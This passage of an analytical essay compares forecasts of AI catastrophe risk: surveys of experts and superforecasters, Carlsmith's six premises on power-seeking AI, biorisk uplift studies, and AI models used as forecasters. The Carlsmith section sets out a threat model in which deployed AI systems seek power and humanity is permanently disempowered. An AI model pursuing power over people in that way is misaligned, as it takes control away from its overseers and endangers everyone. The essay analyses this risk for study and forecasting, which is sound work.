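Panelists also explained their forecasts in writing. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, optimists and pessimists about catastrophe agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk because it leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt, which is the preparation-time link described in the first section. They disagreed about whether a disaster would go on to kill 10% of humanity. Some expected smaller accidents to lead to protective rules before anything that large could happen.

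Panelists also disagreed about which disasters to attribute to AI. Those who thought AI accounted for most of the total catastrophic risk argued that it is becoming involved in every route to catastrophe, so it is hard to imagine one without it. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as large, separate risks. Two people might expect the same pandemic or war, with the same death toll, but give different estimates of AI risk because they classify that event differently. Beliefs about AI capability wouldn't explain that part of the gap between their estimates.

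The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Panelists who expected a restriction early cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that AI was already dangerous enough to warrant one. Those who expected it late argued that voluntary restraint by companies makes government action less necessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a technology after its release.

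The forecast is a poor measure of confidence in human control. Someone might expect a restriction because they think governments are alert, or because they think AI will soon frighten governments into acting. On June 12, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

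The experts' forecasts of AI's benefits may explain why many of them expect AGI this century and still put the chance of catastrophe at 5%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the tenth wave, from June and July 2026. Panelists made forecasts assuming that AI had reached the rapid scenario by 2030, matching or surpassing the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Even then, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by only 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades, and gave growth of 10% or more a one-in-ten chance.

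Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria together killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expected them to cause 500,000 deaths in 2050 after rapid AI progress and 1.65 million after slow progress. Many panelists doubted that treatments discovered by AI would save many lives in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep the number of deaths high. They also expected the world's average life satisfaction to stay almost the same however fast AI advanced.

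These forecasts resemble Narayanan and Kapoor's view that institutions limit how quickly AI changes the world. A person who holds that view may expect institutions to slow harm as well as benefit, but they may not slow both. A new medicine must reach clinics and patients to do good, while a cyberattack or an engineered disease could spread without anyone's cooperation.

### Comparing the same people's answers

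The same panelists forecast AGI in Wave 8 and catastrophe in Wave 9, about a month apart, so the organizers could test whether each person's timeline was related to their risk estimate. Their summaries of the two waves report the questions separately. If about as many experts and superforecasters answered both waves as answered Waves 1 and 8, the sample would be around 264, large enough for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.17. The correlation at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security was larger in magnitude, at −0.25.

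Correlating risk estimates with AGI dates alone would misclassify some panelists. Someone who gives AGI only a 10% chance of arriving this century, but expects it by 2035 if it comes at all, would count as a believer in rapid progress despite strongly doubting that AGI will arrive. Multiplying each panelist's probability of AGI by their probability that it comes before 2050, if it comes at all, would capture both beliefs. The organizers could then compare the result with the same person's estimate of catastrophe by 2050, separately among experts and superforecasters.

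## Risk estimates conditional on a stated AI capability

Correlating LEAP panelists' AGI dates with their estimates of catastrophe wouldn't show whether the dates influenced the estimates. A more direct test is to have everyone assume the same capability and see whether their risk estimates converge. The conditional estimates in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, 0.13% and 23%, were far apart, but they came from dividing medians, not from participants' own answers.

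Conditional answers can also show how much doubt about a capability lowers one person's estimate. The identity in the first section sets a ceiling on this:

P(C given A) / P(C) ≤ 1 / P(A)

Someone who gives the capability a 20% chance can raise their risk estimate at most fivefold when told to assume the capability exists, and by the full fivefold only if they think catastrophe is impossible without it.

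### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, divided the argument that power-seeking AI is an existential risk into six premises and estimated the probability of each. Open Philanthropy then hired the forecasting company Good Judgment to have superforecasters review his report and make their own estimates. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters made their estimates independently. They then debated them on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined in, and everyone could update their estimates until May 2023.

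The premises concern AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from having power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or strategy. Each premise after the first assumes that all the earlier ones are true, so doubt about whether such systems will arrive should affect only the first. The table gives the probabilities that Carlsmith (2023) published in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. All premises refer to the period before 2070.

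| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters' median | Log of the ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 80% | −0.09 | −6% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | −0.05 | −4% |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% | −0.16 | −12% |
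| High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 25% | 0.41 | 30% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% | 0.90 | 65% |
| Catastrophe: that loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 0.38 | 27% |
| All six multiplied together | 5.1% | 0.21% | 1.39 | 100% |

Carlsmith's total is about 25 times the superforecasters'. Because the six probabilities multiply, so do the six ratios between his figures and theirs, and logarithms turn that product into a sum:

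log(5.1 / 0.21) = log(65 / 80) + log(80 / 90) + … + log(95 / 40)

Dividing each premise's term by the total gives that premise's share of the gap. A negative share means the superforecasters gave the premise a higher probability than Carlsmith did.

The premise about AI's arrival contributes −6%, so disagreement about it slightly narrows the gap. If Carlsmith adopted the superforecasters' 80% for that premise, his total estimate would rise to 6.3%, about 30 times theirs. The last three premises together contribute 122%, more than half of it from disempowerment. The superforecasters thought such AI would probably arrive and be hard to align, but that people would usually prevent its failures from becoming disasters.

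Carlsmith regards the last premise as largely a matter of ethics, because it concerns how bad a future under AI control would be. Without that premise, the ratio between the two totals falls from 25 to about 10.

Dividing the argument into premises may have lowered the superforecasters' combined estimate. In what critics call the multiple-stage fallacy, people asked about each step of an argument may forget to assume that all the earlier steps are true, or avoid probabilities close to 100%, so the product comes out too low. When the superforecasters estimated the whole argument directly, their median was 1%, nearly five times the product in the table. Part of that difference arises because the product of the group's medians need not match any individual's product. But one superforecaster gave 15% overall after giving six probabilities that multiply to 0.4%, and another gave 5% after giving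 six that multiply to 0.007%.

The product of the medians was also unstable, falling from about 0.9% in the first round to 0.2% in May 2023, while the median direct estimate rose from 0.3% to 1%. The percentage shares are therefore rough. The negative sign for the first premise is more reliable, because it requires only that the superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith that such AI would arrive.

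Superforecasters who doubted that such AI would arrive tended to give lower estimates of the overall risk. In the first round, 18 of the 21 gave a usable estimate. Six of these thought such AI had at most a 35% chance of becoming feasible by 2070, and their median estimate of the risk was 0.07%. The other twelve put that chance at 60% or more, and their median estimate was 0.6%. Everyone who put the risk at 5% or more was among the twelve.

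Dividing each person's overall risk by their probability for the first premise gives medians of about 0.7% for the six doubters and 0.8% for the other twelve. The doubters apparently considered such AI about as dangerous as the others did, so the common explanation accounts for nearly all the difference between the two groups' medians for overall risk. It accounts for much less of the variation between individuals. Of the twelve who expected such AI, seven still put the risk below 1%, and their estimates as a group ranged from almost zero to 15%.

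Forecasters' estimates for the later premises may also depend on unstated beliefs about capability. A superforecaster could accept that AI will soon meet Carlsmith's definition but doubt that it will become strong enough to overpower humanity, and so give a low probability for disempowerment. The superforecasters' answers about AGI suggest similar reasoning. They gave AGI only a 40% chance by 2070, half their figure for Carlsmith's systems, so they probably thought of AGI as more demanding. Assuming AGI arrives by 2070, they put the chance of existential catastrophe from loss of control at 6%.

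The superforecasters' 6% is close to the 7.9% that Carlsmith's numbers imply for the systems he describes (5.1 / 0.65), but it covers the period to 2200, while his figure covers only the period to 2070. The answers don't show whether the superforecasters gave a higher number because they imagined more capable AI or because they had 130 more years to consider.

Carlsmith revised his view only somewhat. The reviewers' written arguments hadn't persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on long-range questions, where they have less of a track record. But he reasoned that if higher estimates from them would have made him more confident in his own, lower ones should make him less confident.

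### Biological risk and a test passed early

Carlsmith's premises describe AI that did not exist when the superforecasters assessed them. In a study published in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about much more specific capabilities, one of which AI had already reached by then.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters for the probability that humans would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It also asked how their estimates would change in 13 scenarios, each with a different AI capability. The median expert's estimate was 0.3% with no assumption about AI capability, and 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory knowledge in early 2026. The generalists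 gave similar answers.

A fivefold increase is possible only for someone who gives the capability at most a 20% chance of arriving by early 2026, because the increase is capped at a factor of 1 / P(A). Most participants expected it later than that, with a median date after 2030. In this case, doubt about an AI capability apparently kept risk estimates low.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar result with a simple risk model built partly on historical cases. In this model, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0% once AI has given many more people certain abilities.

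The doubt was mistaken. In April 2025, the Institute and the biosecurity organization SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the top team. *AI and Biological Risk* reports that o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own fields. A participant who stood by their answer about the scenario should then have raised their estimate to about 1.5%.

A later survey suggests that forecasters in general did not raise their estimates. After the research nonprofit Active Site approached it in August 2025, the Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%. The new question also counted outbreaks that caused at least $1 trillion in damage, which should have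 raised the estimate slightly.

This is indirect evidence, because the two surveys may have had few participants in common and some people in the second may not have known about o3's score. Others may have decided that the test was less informative than it had seemed. When AI passes a test five or ten years earlier than expected, people can conclude either that the danger is closer or that the test requires less capability than they thought.

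Some forecasters may also have believed that AI had the capability and still answered 0.3% because they expected safeguards. In the July study, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to carry out a dangerous laboratory procedure. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required suppliers of genetic material to screen customers and orders.

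Parry and colleagues ran a better test in the later survey by questioning the same people before and after they learned something new about AI's abilities. Active Site had run an eight-week trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work, some with only the internet and some with AI models as well. Before seeing the results, the median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, so AI gave no measurable help.

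Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 had lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 had left it unchanged and nine had raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Forecasters who learned that AI was less capable than they had thought therefore tended to become a little less worried, as the common explanation predicts, but nearly half didn't change their estimates at all. (They had also seen each other's forecasts by then, which may have contributed to the change.)

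Hypothetical results seem to have affected the risk estimates more than the real result did. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded. The median risk estimate was then 0.7%. Before the real trial, the median forecaster had expected 27% of the AI group to succeed but had put the risk at only 0.3%. The comparison isn't exact, because the median forecaster had also expected more than 5% of the internet group to succeed. Still, people seem to react more strongly to a capability when they are asked to assume it than when they believe in it. If so, conditional forecasts exaggerate the effect of capability beliefs.

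The superforecasters had lower expectations of AI than the virologists, and they predicted the trial's result more accurately. They expected 16% of the AI group to succeed, while the virologists expected 40%. The 15 most accurate forecasters estimated the risk at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole sample.

### AI models as forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the dashboard of AI-made forecasts mentioned earlier, also includes conditional questions. Once a week, each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources.

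The ensemble contains the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Each model family is limited to one model. At launch the four were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. AIRO's headline figure is the unweighted median of their forecasts. On September 10, the ensemble's forecast was a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe within 12 months and a 0.47% chance by the end of 2030.

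For the conditional questions, each model first forecasts the highest score that any AI will have on the index six months later. The median forecast for March 10, 2027 was 176. Each model then forecasts the risk assuming faster or slower progress than it predicted. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, across the ensemble, estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 when each model assumed a score at its own 75th percentile, which it gave a one-in-four chance of exceeding. That factor would raise the headline estimate from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

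The models therefore give higher risk estimates when AI progress is faster, but a surprise of this size changes their estimates by much less than people's estimates differ from one another. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts' median estimate for 2030 was 35 times the superforecasters'. If each such surprise multiplied the risk by 1.42, it would take about ten of them to multiply it by 35. Real surprises may not compound this way, and a large jump in capability might raise the risk disproportionately.

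LEAP's experts considered much larger differences in progress. In Wave 9, they estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe on the assumption that AI reached either the slow or the rapid scenario by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute gives these medians, shown here beside the experts' estimates without any assumption:

| Deadline | Slow progress | No assumption | Rapid progress | Rapid / slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
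| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% | 5 |

If two people accepted these conditional estimates, but one was certain of slow progress and the other of rapid progress, their risk estimates would differ by a factor of 12.5 for 2030 and a factor of five for 2100. Beliefs about progress by 2030 could therefore produce a gap for 2100 almost as large as the 5.6-fold gap between experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, but only if the two groups were certain of opposite scenarios. Even then, those beliefs could not produce a gap close to the 167-fold one in the 2023 collaboration.

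The ratio is largest for 2030, as one would expect, because AI in the slow scenario is still only a capable assistant by then and has little time to become more dangerous. By 2100, even slow progress might have produced much more powerful systems.

The extra risk that experts saw in the rapid scenario seems to come almost entirely from AI. Given rapid progress, they put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, which leaves about 5% for causes other than AI. Given slow progress, the median expert attributed roughly 30% of the total risk to AI, so an AI risk of 2% implies a total of nearly 7%, again leaving about 5% for other causes. These figures are rough because they combine medians, but they suggest that the rapid scenario didn't simply make the experts gloomier, since that should have raised their estimates for other dangers too.

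The AI models' forecasts do not independently support the experts' view, because the models can read published surveys while forecasting and were trained on text that includes many arguments about AI risk. All four models come from OpenAI and Anthropic, so they may also make similar errors.

To illustrate the problem, Kauk compares how language models and researchers answered the question about extinction from AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The middle 90% of 241 language models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the middle 90% of researchers answered between 0% and 70%. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written, which would suggest a consensus that doesn't exist among humans.

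He also found that more expensive models produced higher estimates, from 7.0% for a typical model at the cheapest end to 13.2% for one at the most expensive end. Price is an imperfect guide to capability, and newer models did not produce higher estimates than older ones. But if the pattern holds, replacing AIRO's models with more capable ones could raise its forecasts even if nothing in the world had changed.

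### Correlation, cause and scoring

A higher risk estimate conditional on faster AI progress doesn't necessarily mean that faster progress increases the risk. In Alexander's example, the economy may well be worse the year after the Democrats win an election, but perhaps they won because the economy was already bad. A forecast conditional on their winning is correct if it reflects this correlation, even though it doesn't show whether voting for Democrats harms the economy.

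The same could be true of AI. Suppose there is an even chance that AI companies enter a reckless race (all the numbers here are invented). In a race, AI has an 80% chance of reaching some milestone and the risk of catastrophe is 4%, whether or not AI reaches it. Without a race, the milestone has a 20% chance and the risk is 1%, again regardless of the milestone. The conditional risks are then:

risk given the milestone = 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 1% = 3.4%

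risk without the milestone = 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.6%

Reaching the milestone appears to double the risk, although it has no effect at all. It is only evidence that the companies are racing.

Despite this objection, conditional forecasts can be used to divide a disagreement into parts, as with Carlsmith's premises, because the arithmetic holds whatever connects capability with catastrophe. The objection matters when someone wants to know whether slowing AI progress would reduce the risk, or whether a skeptic who came to expect faster progress would become more worried. In the example, a skeptic should become more worried on learning that the milestone was close because companies were racing, but not on learning that it was close because of a lucky discovery.

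Alexander describes a possible remedy, which is to combine many conditional forecasts that hold other variables fixed. In the invented example, forecasts that specified whether there was a race would show a risk of 4% with or without the milestone, so the milestone's apparent effect would disappear. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, which is too many for human forecasters but feasible for AI. At least one company already does something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method can correct only for variables that someone thought to include.

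It is also unclear how good AI models are at ordinary conditional questions. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year before his essay, and the models did significantly worse than on traditional questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand the questions. The experts he spoke to expect gradual improvement and think the models are still behind top superforecasters. The Institute is preparing a new benchmark. AIRO's factor of 1.42 therefore comes from a kind of forecast that AI has not yet been shown to make as accurately as traditional ones.

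Human conditional forecasts are hard to check too. If the condition is never met, the forecast can't be scored, and prediction markets return the bets. Even when it is met, the absence of a rare disaster is very weak evidence, as with the tournament's estimates for 2030. Suppose o3's result counts as fulfilling the Institute's scenario and 2028 passes without a large human-caused epidemic. That would favor an estimate of 0.3% over one of 1.5% by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.01 to 1.

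To get around this, the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and replay it repeatedly to measure the effect, then compare the result with an AI's forecast. This should show whether AI models can tell correlation from cause in a world much simpler than ours. Skill at the game might not carry over to questions about AI catastrophe, where researchers can't replay events to measure the effect of a change.

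Another approach is to split the conditional question into smaller ones. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a model that divides a harmful scenario into steps. Experts then estimate how quantities such as the number of attempted attacks and the chance of success at each stage would change at different levels of AI capability. Some of these quantities may be easier to check than the overall risk. The method could still suffer from the multiple-stage fallacy, and it leaves out any route to disaster that nobody thought of.

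Errors about AI progress also affect the forecasts, since forecasters have to judge how likely the condition is. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it did so in September. If AIRO's models underestimate progress in the same way, a score to which they give a 25% chance may be the normal outcome. Correcting this would multiply their estimate for 2030 by roughly 1.4, a small change compared with the differences between human forecasters.

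Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, is more worried about forecasts of everything other than capability. She writes that people known for good forecasts about AI earned their reputation mainly on technical questions. In Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, for example, the technical predictions mostly came true and the political and cultural ones mostly didn't. When a question specifies what AI can do, much of what forecasters still have to predict is how companies, voters and governments will respond, and even the best forecasters have a weaker record on that.
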